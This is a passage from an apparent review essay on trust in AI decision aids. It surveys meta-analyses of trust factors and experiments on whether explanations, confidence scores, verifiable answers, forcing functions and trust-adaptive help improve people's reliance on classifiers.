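The three strongest factors are beliefs, attitudes and social pressures, which a designer can't build directly into a product. Perceived ability ranks first partly because believing that a system is competent is so close to trusting it. Yu defines social influence as the sense that people important to you think you should use AI. This factor is the closest in the table to Siau and Wang's item on other users' reviews, and it supports their view that other people's opinions matter.

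Human-likeness has a higher average than performance, but the margins of error overlap, so the data don't show which matters more. Robots may be different. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of the uncanny valley and trust, cites an older meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues in which a robot's characteristics and performance had the strongest influence on trust.

The wide ranges in the last column are another reason not to treat these averages as instructions for building trust. Performance has almost no relationship with trust in some settings and a strong one in others. The correlation also depends somewhat on how trust is measured. In Yu, performance correlates at 0.28 with the trust people report and at 0.14 with trusting behaviour. In a talk on the Kaplan study, Hancock (2021), one of its contributors, called the research base on trust in AI "threadbare" and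 said that reliability remains critical but lacks an agreed objective measure.

### Raising trust in good and bad systems

Most of these lists treat trust as a means to acceptance. Siau and Wang value trust because it is "key in ensuring the acceptance" of AI, and the NIST draft warns that technical quality alone "won't ensure widespread adoption". *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, studies acceptance directly and finds that capability is one of the AI characteristics that drive it. Even a factor that predicts acceptance very well may not show whether people should accept an AI system.

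One example comes from a press release that Siau's university issued in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Careaga (2018), *After Uber, Tesla incidents, can artificial intelligence be trusted?*, described Siau and Wang's article and suggested that the first self-driving cars might have a humanoid "chauffeur" behind the wheel to ease concerns. A humanoid might well make passengers calmer, but it would not help the car detect a pedestrian, and passengers would be just as calm in a car with faulty sensors.

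Sociability has the same weakness. The finding in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026) gives companies a motive to make their systems seem warmer, but a system that gives poor medical advice can be as warm as one that gives good advice. Reviews are a more mixed case, because users can report faults such as crashes or clumsy menus, but a reviewer who believed a wrong answer may still give the system five stars. Hancock drew the general conclusion in his talk: "Our Model can be Used to Increase Trust, even in Malevolent Systems!" The abstract of the Kaplan study says more neutrally that designers can use its findings to raise or lower trust as needed.

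Higher trust can also go with worse results. Yu found a correlation of −0.38 between trust and how well people performed a task with AI help, based on only two articles. In one, people designed meals with AI advice, and those who trusted the AI more relied more on its incorrect predictions. In the other, people who trusted the AI more made more classification errors. The AI in these studies made mistakes that participants could have avoided, so the result applies when trust exceeds the AI's quality and is little evidence about AI that is nearly always right.

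Defenders of the lists can answer that distrust also does harm. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describe how skepticism toward algorithms keeps people from using systems that would help them. A hospital that ignores a good diagnostic tool loses more than the teams that ignored accurate advice in the street game. Defenders can also point to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), which concludes that more trustworthy systems often seem more trustworthy to users, although accuracy alone does not determine whether they do.

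A more attractive design can help the people who use a tool, but only if the tool is more accurate than they are. Suppose a scanning tool finds 90 of every 100 tumours and the doctors in a clinic find 80 without it. If they refuse to use the tool because it looks crude, they miss ten tumours they could have found. A design that persuades them to follow the tool would let them find those ten. But the same design on a tool that finds only 70 tumours would lead them to miss ten more than before. Improving the design is therefore a good idea only once somebody has established how accurate the tool is, and doctors can't judge that from the design.

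Doctors who follow even the better tool will miss ten of every hundred tumours. A friendlier design cannot help them find those ten because it is the same for every scan, whereas an explanation can differ between scans.

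## Explanations attached to a classifier's advice

An explanation can differ from case to case, so it could in principle help a doctor decide which of a tool's readings to doubt. Researchers have tested this mostly with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as genuine and fake reviews. In the standard experiment, a classifier predicts the category of each case and a person makes the final decision. Some participants see only the prediction, others also see an explanation, and often a third group works without help. The researchers score everyone's decisions against the known right answers.

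To measure the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare people who get explained advice with people who get the same advice unexplained. People with explained advice may do better than people working alone simply because the advice is good. Most classifiers can also supply a confidence score, which estimates the chance that a prediction is right. Showing this score takes almost no effort, so an explanation should improve on it to be worth adding.

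Some explanations in these experiments mark the parts of the input that pushed the classifier toward its prediction, such as particular words in a review. Others show similar cases from the data. Still others describe a small change that would have reversed the prediction, such as an extra £2,000 of income on a loan application.

### Making a feature-weight explanation

The most common form gives each part of the input a weight. One popular method, LIME, needs no access to the classifier's internal workings. To explain why a classifier called a beer review negative, LIME makes many copies of the review with words deleted at random and runs the classifier on each copy. It then looks for weights that make this formula fit the results as well as possible, especially for the copies most like the original:

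classifier's score ≈ starting value + sum of the weights of the words still present

If deleting "watery" tends to lower the predicted probability that a review is negative from 90% to 65%, "watery" gets a weight of about 0.25. The interface then highlights the words with the largest weights. These weights only approximate how the classifier behaves, and adding them together works poorly for phrases like "not bad", where one word changes the effect of another.

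The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, divides a prediction among its features by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they can be added. Suppose a model gives an average person a 24% chance of a high income. Knowing only someone's occupation raises this to 40%, knowing only their education raises it to 34%, and knowing both raises it to 60%. Occupation adds 16 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 21. Education adds 10 or 20, so its share is 15. The two shares and the starting 24 add up to the prediction of 60%.

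Both methods produce a display whether the prediction is right or wrong. The hope is that the display for a wrong prediction will look odd, for example because the highlighted words have nothing to do with the prediction.

### Beer, books and law school questions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed early experiments that seemed to confirm that explanations help, and found that the AI would nearly always have scored higher without the human. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will improve their scores, as the aid did for Anna in the example of 100 answers.

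Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

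About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME usually provided the explanation by highlighting words that supported the AI's answer and, in some versions, words that supported the opposite answer. In 2020 no automated method could write a reasonable explanation of an LSAT answer, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations, including a plausible argument for each wrong option.

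On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence score they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the other tasks, people with the AI's answer and confidence score also did better than either people or the AI alone, and no form of explanation produced a significant further gain.

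This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Participants had become more likely to accept its answers, whether or not they were correct. The AI judged 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly and 8 incorrectly. If an explanation leads someone to accept one more correct judgement and one more incorrect one, their score stays the same, but they accept an extra 12.5% of the AI's errors and only an extra 2.4% of its correct judgements.

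Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on books and so learned to rely on it less. But they also report that people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes on books, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion. The exception is a reason to doubt that explanations always make people accept more wrong answers, but nobody has established what caused it.

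The quality of the explanations did not seem to be the main problem. In one version of the review tasks, a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand. More participants found the AI useful in this version than with confidence scores alone (70% against 57% for beer, and 65% against 49% for books), but they did not make better decisions. Participants' descriptions of how they used the AI help explain why. In a sample of those who had seen explanations, 9% mentioned using them to skim the text and only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. One participant who did check wrote that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times".

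Confidence scores were also hard to improve on. When the researchers divided each set of reviews into the 25 with the highest confidence and the 25 with the lowest, they found seven of the AI's eight errors in the low-confidence half, so participants could have used the scores alone to choose which reviews to reread. The researchers then tried "adaptive" explanations, which presented the case for both answers only when confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

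### Confidence without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a smaller experiment that ran into the same problem. In it, 72 online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and practised on 20 cases before the 40 that counted. They made their own prediction first and then decided whether to keep it or use the AI's.

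The researchers included equal numbers of cases from five levels of AI confidence, from barely above 50% to nearly 100%. Half the participants saw the confidence score in a form such as "correct 8 times out of 10". Participants who did not see the score used the AI's prediction about equally often at every level. Those who saw it used the prediction much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to use it a little less when confidence was below 60%. This case-by-case calibration appeared even among participants who had to choose whether to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction.

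Final accuracy did not improve, because knowing when to doubt the AI helps only people who have a better answer or a way to find one. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When its confidence was low, the case was usually hard for people too, so going back to their own answer did not help. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI and telling them so, but this made no clear difference.

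A second experiment replaced the confidence score with a Shapley chart, whose coloured bars showed how far each fact pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers expected uncertain predictions to have no dominant bars, which might warn people to be careful. But participants used the AI's prediction about as often at every level of confidence, like those who had seen neither a score nor a chart, and their final accuracy was no better. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The result is stronger evidence that people do not easily read uncertainty from a bar chart than that explanations in general are useless.

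### Empty and misleading explanations

If explanations persuade people mainly by being present, whatever they contain, then empty ones should work too. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using an app that recommended food. They took the idea from the photocopier study, in which people let others jump the queue for an uninformative reason. Thirty people used the app with no explanation, a real explanation, or an empty one that offered a justification without any information. The results suggest that empty explanations can produce about as much trust as real ones, but the study had too few people to detect a modest difference.

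A larger experiment, *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), used an unreliable system on a task whose answers people could hardly judge. Its 162 participants saw either the system's predictions alone or predictions with potentially misleading explanations. Those who saw explanations rated their trust significantly higher. By the test from Jacovi and colleagues, that extra trust was unwarranted because the system's quality had not caused it. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) found that explanations designed to hide a model's biases could mislead even experts in the field into trusting it.

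Bad explanations do not always persuade people, however. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when its advice came with plausible but bogus explanations than when it came with none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never increased people's reported trust, and they reduced it for the most accurate classifier tested. Participants also distrusted a classifier that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation came with it.

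Explanations may be most misleading when people have little else to go on, which would reconcile these results. Almost anyone can form an opinion about a song, and people soon notice when a classifier is nearly always wrong on an easy task. The participants in *Explaining the Unexplainable* had no such way to check the advice. If this interpretation is right, explanations are most dangerous when people most need advice, but the studies differ in too many other respects to confirm it.

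### The pooled evidence

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task and the display, so it helps to combine them. Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). This is weak on the paper's own scale, where weak means 0.1 to 0.3, although the abstract calls it moderate. The correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

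The result also varies a good deal between studies. The paper's estimate of that variation implies that the true correlation is between roughly zero and 0.4 in most settings. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result mainly reflects how much trust people reported, and it does not show whether they trusted the systems that deserved it.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled evidence on accuracy instead. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) The analysis covers 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on classification tasks with right and wrong answers. Haag compared explained advice with no advice and, separately, with unexplained advice. Each result is a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

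| Explained advice compared with | Participants | All studies | Low risk of bias | Some concerns | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.37 | No studies |
| Unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a random person with explained advice would outscore a random person with no advice about 64% of the time. With a difference of 0.09, a person with explained advice would outscore one with unexplained advice about 52.5% of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where individual scores typically varied by about 5 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 would add less than half a point.

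The two figures are compatible because the first includes the benefit of having an AI's prediction at all, while the second includes only what the explanation adds. Most of the benefit of explained advice evidently comes from the advice itself. A company that compared staff using its explained system only with unaided staff could easily credit the explanations for gains that came from the classifier's accuracy.

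Even the small gain from explained over unexplained advice may be too high an estimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were not describing how participants were assigned to groups and excluding many participants from the analysis. The gain was largest in the studies with the highest risk and only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which could easily be chance. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07, and its confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. The benefit of explained advice over no advice was larger in the studies with a lower risk of bias, so weak methods do not explain it.

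The form of the explanation made no clear difference. The estimated effects were 0.11 for feature weights, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for descriptions of what would have changed the prediction, but these estimates are too uncertain to rank. Haag counted advice with a confidence score as unexplained advice. This may make explanations look slightly worse than they are, because some studies compared them with advice that already included a useful score.

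Atf and Lewis find that explanations are associated with more trust, while Haag finds that they add little accuracy. Both findings can be true because the link with trust is weak and people do not always act on their trust. When they do, their accuracy improves only to the extent that the extra advice they accept is right. Anna's aid led her to accept five more answers but gave her only three more correct decisions. If explanations are more persuasive when the AI is wrong, the gain is smaller.

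### Wrong scores for job applicants

Most of these experiments required people to accept or reject a prediction outright, but in practice people often adjust a number they are given. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied such adjustments with 218 participants, 40% of whom had experience as recruiters. Each read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw an AI's score for each applicant's suitability, and gave their own score from 0 to 100. Three of the AI's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. The researchers had set the correct scores with the help of six graduate students in organisational psychology.

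Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications, including work experience and final grade, had affected the AI's score. When the score was too low, the bars were also too low. For one applicant, the chart showed that the final grade and English skills had lowered the score, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Participants could have discovered the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV.

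The researchers expected this to happen through what they call expectation violation. A participant who reads a good CV and then sees a poor score is surprised and looks again, and a chart that contradicts the CV should increase the surprise. After each applicant, participants rated how closely the AI's score matched their expectations.

Surprise seemed to matter. Participants found the inaccurate scores less expected than the accurate ones, trusted the AI less after seeing them (2.53 against 2.97 on a five-point scale), and moved further away from them (27 points against 15). Statistically, surprise accounted for all of the difference in trust and part of the difference in behaviour. But participants reported surprise and trust at almost the same time, so the study can't show that one caused the other. Hunsicker and colleagues also made surprise central only after registering a somewhat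 different plan for the study.

The charts did not make people more surprised by the wrong scores. They made people feel they understood the AI better, but people who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not. The charts made no clear difference when the scores were accurate. Trust ratings hardly differed between the two groups, so the harm would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

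This last comparison was exploratory, meaning that it was not one of the researchers' main predictions, and it needs repeating. The AI's errors were also unusually large and all in the same direction. Even so, the conditions were favorable for explanations, because participants had the evidence in front of them and the chart listed which five items to check. The problem may be that the chart agreed with the score. A participant who looked only at those two would have seen consistent signs of a poor applicant, and the low score itself probably pulled their own estimate down.

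### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

Results like these have led some researchers to reject the whole approach. In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, lists five false assumptions behind such work, the fifth being that explanations can calibrate users' trust. The criticism applies to explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, as with LIME, and not to models simple enough for experts to follow directly.

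Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and did not weigh the content of each one. When the AI was wrong, participants made their best decisions with the designs they liked and trusted least. A design that users like may therefore be poor at helping them catch errors.

The explanations themselves can also be inaccurate. An explanation built from a second, simpler model may not match what the first model does. Some methods for highlighting images produce nearly the same picture after researchers have scrambled the model's internal settings, so the picture reveals little about what the model has learned. In another case, a method gave almost the same explanation for why a picture of a dog was a husky and why it was a flute, so the explanation could not help anyone tell which label was right.

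Afroogh and colleagues also present this as a logical dilemma. If the second model matched the first completely and people could understand it, the first would no longer be opaque or need explaining. If the two models differ, users need an account of where they differ, and that account may itself need explaining. They conclude that experts should test and certify AI systems, and that users should rely on the results much as patients take paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully knowing how it works. For individual decisions, they favour interfaces that make people stop and ask why a recommendation might be wrong.

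The dilemma is the weakest part of the case because an explanation can calibrate trust without matching the model completely. It only has to look noticeably different, often enough, when the model is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, confidence scores made people rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, even though such scores reveal nothing about how a model works. A rough explanation could do the same if its flaws appeared mainly when the model was wrong. Only experiments can show whether existing explanations do this.

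A defender of explanations can also argue that researchers have mostly tested the wrong kind. Bansal and colleagues point out that many methods are designed to give the most convincing explanation, when users need one that helps them notice faulty reasoning. They give the example of a medical model that had learned to treat a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors who could see this rule recognised it as a false pattern in the data. However, the model was of the directly readable kind that Afroogh and colleagues exempt, and the doctors had time to examine its general rules and weren't making a decision about one patient, so the example supports readable models more than it supports highlights added to opaque ones.

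The best defence of explanations is that their effects vary between studies, so an average gain close to zero could reflect real gains on some tasks and losses on others. Comparing explained with unexplained advice, Haag attributes most of the variation to five unusual results, and argues that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. Hunsicker and colleagues, despite their own findings, cite earlier studies in which explanations helped people recognise inaccurate output. The small improvement in discrimination among Schemmer and colleagues' hotel reviewers also suggests that explanations can help.

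Certification can establish how many tumours a tool misses, but doctors still have to work out which scans contain the missed ones. Asking them to stop and think about every scan may help, but it takes time and gives them no hint about where to look.

On the present evidence, Afroogh and colleagues are right about the usual form of the assumption. A designer who adds highlights or bars to a classifier's advice has no good reason to expect better calibrated trust, and some reason to fear that people will accept more errors. But they have not shown that every explanation must fail. Defenders of explanations would have a much stronger case if they could predict which ones will succeed. One proposal is that success depends on how much work an explanation saves someone checking the answer.

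## Maze puzzles: when explanations make errors cheaper to catch

Checking an AI's answer sometimes takes as much effort as doing the task without help. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this accounts for many of the disappointing results with explanations. Reading a written argument for an LSAT answer, for example, is about as much work as thinking through the question. If they are right, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check. The team tested this in five studies with 731 online workers. They chose mazes because a large maze is hard to solve, but anyone can see whether a line drawn through it crosses a wall.

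### The task

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, and participants had to find the true exit. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests.

Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw its route there, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then did the scored mazes without it. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was, because that would have affected their trust.

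### What reduced over-reliance

In the table, a positive estimate means that people accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions under the first condition than under the second.

| Conditions compared | Maze | People | Estimate (95% interval) | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, first condition against second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, highlighted path | Easy | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | No clear difference |
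| No explanation, highlighted path | Medium | 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | No clear difference |
| No explanation, highlighted path | Hard | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 times as high |
| Written directions, highlighted path | Medium | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 times as high |
| Written directions, highlighted path | Hard | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 times as high |
| Bonus of 1 cent, bonus of 50 cents | Hard | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 times as high |
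| No explanation, highlighted path (with bonuses) | Hard | 114 | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 12 times as high |

Judging by their size, the estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, the usual unit for yes-or-no outcomes. The last column converts them to odds ratios on that assumption. A ratio of 5.7 means that someone who accepts half of the wrong suggestions without an explanation would accept about 15% of them with the highlighted path.

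The path made no difference on easy mazes, as predicted, because people could solve those quickly anyway. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes, but the result was too uncertain to confirm this. It clearly helped on hard mazes, and it helped again in the study with bonuses. People given written directions for the same route had to trace them step by step, and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people given no explanation.

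A small exploratory study made the errors even more obvious. On hard mazes, 16 people saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong suggestion, but each person saw only about three, so the true rate of accepting them could still be a few per cent.

The highlighted path also improved accuracy on hard mazes, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. Since the AI was right four times in five, people who simply became more suspicious would have rejected many right suggestions and scored worse. The path therefore seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The study does not show whether the path also raised trust, because the researchers tried to keep trust constant and did not study it as an outcome.

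The last study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. The 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation. The amount offered with the explanation fell each time they chose it and rose each time they refused it. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

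### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results with a cost-benefit account from behavioural economics. A person given AI advice can accept it, do the task alone, or check the advice and do the task only if the advice is wrong. Accepting takes no effort but lets errors through. Checking is worthwhile when the expected gain from catching an error exceeds the effort. An explanation can change the person's choice only if it makes checking take less effort than doing the task unaided. People need not weigh these options consciously, and they may value effort very differently.

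Suppose that a correct answer earns 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and anyone who solves a maze gets it right. Suppose also that solving a hard maze is as unwelcome as losing 15 cents, following written directions as losing 12, and looking along a highlighted path as losing 2. One time in five, the check reveals an error and the person has to solve the maze as well. The three options are then worth:

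accepting = 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents

solving alone = 50 − 15 = 35 cents

checking first = 50 − cost of checking − 0.2 × 15

| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, no explanation | 40 | 35 | Not possible | Accept |
| Hard maze, written directions | 40 | 35 | 35 | Accept |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 40 | 35 | 45 | Check |
| Hard maze, highlighted path, reward of 1 cent | 0.8 | −14 | −4 | Accept |
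| Easy maze (solving costs 2, checking 1) | 40 | 48 | 48.6 | Check or solve |

On the easy maze, this person would catch the AI's errors with or without the path, so the path cannot reduce over-reliance.

By the same arithmetic, if the AI is right 99% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 49.5 cents and checking the highlighted path is worth 47.85 cents. A sensible person therefore stops checking, and the few remaining errors get through. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this person still relies on the AI appropriately, because reliance should be judged by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, not by how the case turned out. That is a fair way to judge the person's decision, but it doesn't help a patient whose scan the AI misread. The patient's loss also affects the doctor's decision to check only as far as the doctor takes it into account.

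The bonus study is the best evidence that people weigh effort against reward, because the same people saw the same kinds of maze and only the reward changed. The results for different explanations could have other causes. A blue line may simply catch the eye, and people who follow written directions may lose their place.

The paper's appendix reports a less favorable result from two studies the team registered before turning to mazes. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers stopped both studies early when no large effect appeared. They suggest that five paragraphs were still easy to search, and many participants did report skimming or scanning the text. This fits the cost-benefit account, but it is weak support because the researchers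 proposed it after seeing the result.

### Answers that people can verify

Fok and Weld claim more generally that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 tests of AI advice with explanations, taken from earlier papers, by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

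| Explanation lets people verify the answer | Tests | Better than both person and AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | All 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, but advice with confidence scores and no explanation also achieved this |

The five successes include the maze studies, two sets of factual questions and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public. A stricter test would be to classify the explanations before running the experiments.

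The type of explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader verify the answer. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer by reading that one sentence. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlighting saves the reader no work, because they still have to read the rest of the review, which may say that the film was terrible.

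Fok and Weld compare verifiable tasks to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Most tasks in research on explanations are not verifiable. For example, nobody can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome also depends on events that have not happened yet. Fok and Weld also classify detecting fake reviews, judging sentiment and most medical uses as unverifiable.

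Even in a maze, an explanation may help people check an answer in only one direction. A legal path proves that an exit is reachable, but a path through a wall does not prove that no other route exists. In the experiments, a path through a wall was a reliable sign of error only because the researchers had designed them that way. Medical scans have a similar problem. When a tool marks a suspected tumour, the doctor can examine that spot. But the tool does not mark the tumours it misses, so the doctor can check for those only by searching everything it left unmarked.

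An explanation that cannot prove an answer right may still expose a serious fault, as when a lung cancer classifier highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. An AI can be wrong for plausible reasons, so its explanation looks fine. It can also be right for bad reasons, so a person who rejects its answer because of the explanation either makes a mistake or has to solve the problem from scratch.

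An explanation can help users verify an answer without describing how the AI reached it. Users can confirm that a legal path leads out of a maze however the AI found it, but most could not check an answer using an accurate list of a large model's numerical weights. One objection to explanations added afterwards is that they misdescribe the model. This objection is weaker for single decisions with checkable answers, but someone who wants to know whether a model will work in a new hospital still needs to know how it actually works.

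Someone who catches an AI's error still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but always gives a verifiable explanation. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake is 50% accurate. Both accept the AI's right answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so Avery reaches 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55%. Even this AI helps them a little, but Blake still makes far more mistakes.

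### Making people think first

When designers can't make AI advice easier to check, they can make it harder to accept without thinking. Medicine has long used checklists and diagnostic pauses, called cognitive forcing functions, for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would cut.

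In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs. In the first, people had to click to see the suggestion. In the second, they had to decide before seeing it and could then revise their choice. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds, with a message that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People with no AI picked it 49% of the time on the same meals, so even with the forcing designs, people did worse with a wrong AI than with none. Over-reliance on the AI for the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference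 that could be due to chance.

The forcing designs did not improve overall scores either. Across all meals, people identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on the meals with correct suggestions fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People rejected more wrong advice but apparently benefited less from correct advice.

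Afroogh and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that people handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. That evidence is based on correlations between ratings and performance. On average, the forcing designs scored slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and preference (3.62 against 3.78), but neither gap was statistically significant. Both gaps were larger and significant among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also gained most from the forcing designs.

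Vasconcelos and colleagues fit these results into their own account, in which a highlighted path makes the AI's answer easier to check, whereas a forcing function makes it harder to rely on the AI without thinking. Forcing functions work for tasks where answers can't be verified quickly, but they take users extra time on every case, including the many where the AI is right.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

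One way to reduce that burden is to intervene only when a person seems likely to misjudge the AI's advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tried this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing from lists of symptoms. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then made a final choice. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

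Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their next mistake. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when trust was below 5. This reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13 to 31%, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 10 to 19%. Always showing supporting explanations worked less well and made the doctors' decisions worse. When trust was above 8, showing reasons the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%. A forced 10-second pause also helped at high trust, so part of the benefit may come from slowing people down.

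The combined approach also worked with a real language model on the science questions, in a test with 60 people. It cut under-reliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4% and over-reliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%. As with RAIR and RSR, the two rates would add up to 100% if people switched at random, but here a lower total is better. Across moments of low or high trust, the total was 83.5% without the adaptive help and 68.2% with it, so people could already tell good advice from bad to some extent, and the help made them better at it.

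Low trust is sometimes justified, however. In one version of the science task, the AI was overconfident and right only 64% of the time, while people working alone scored 67%. Supporting explanations helped most in this version, which suggests that participants judged the content of the explanations rather than just deferring to the AI. But a persuasive explanation for a worse system could do harm, and Srinivasan and Thomason warn that developers could use information about users' trust to manipulate them.

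The method relied on people rating their trust after every question, which is an obstacle to using it in practice. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from each person's interactions instead, but none of their methods could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer each time, while a doctor may not learn it for months, if ever.

### Which interventions helped in 22 studies

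Raees and Papangelis counted how often interventions improved appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. The counts do not add up to 22 because the categories overlap and some studies fit none of them.

| Effect on appropriate reliance | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 7 | Forcing functions, explanations in the form of logical deductions, second opinions, changing the effort of checking |
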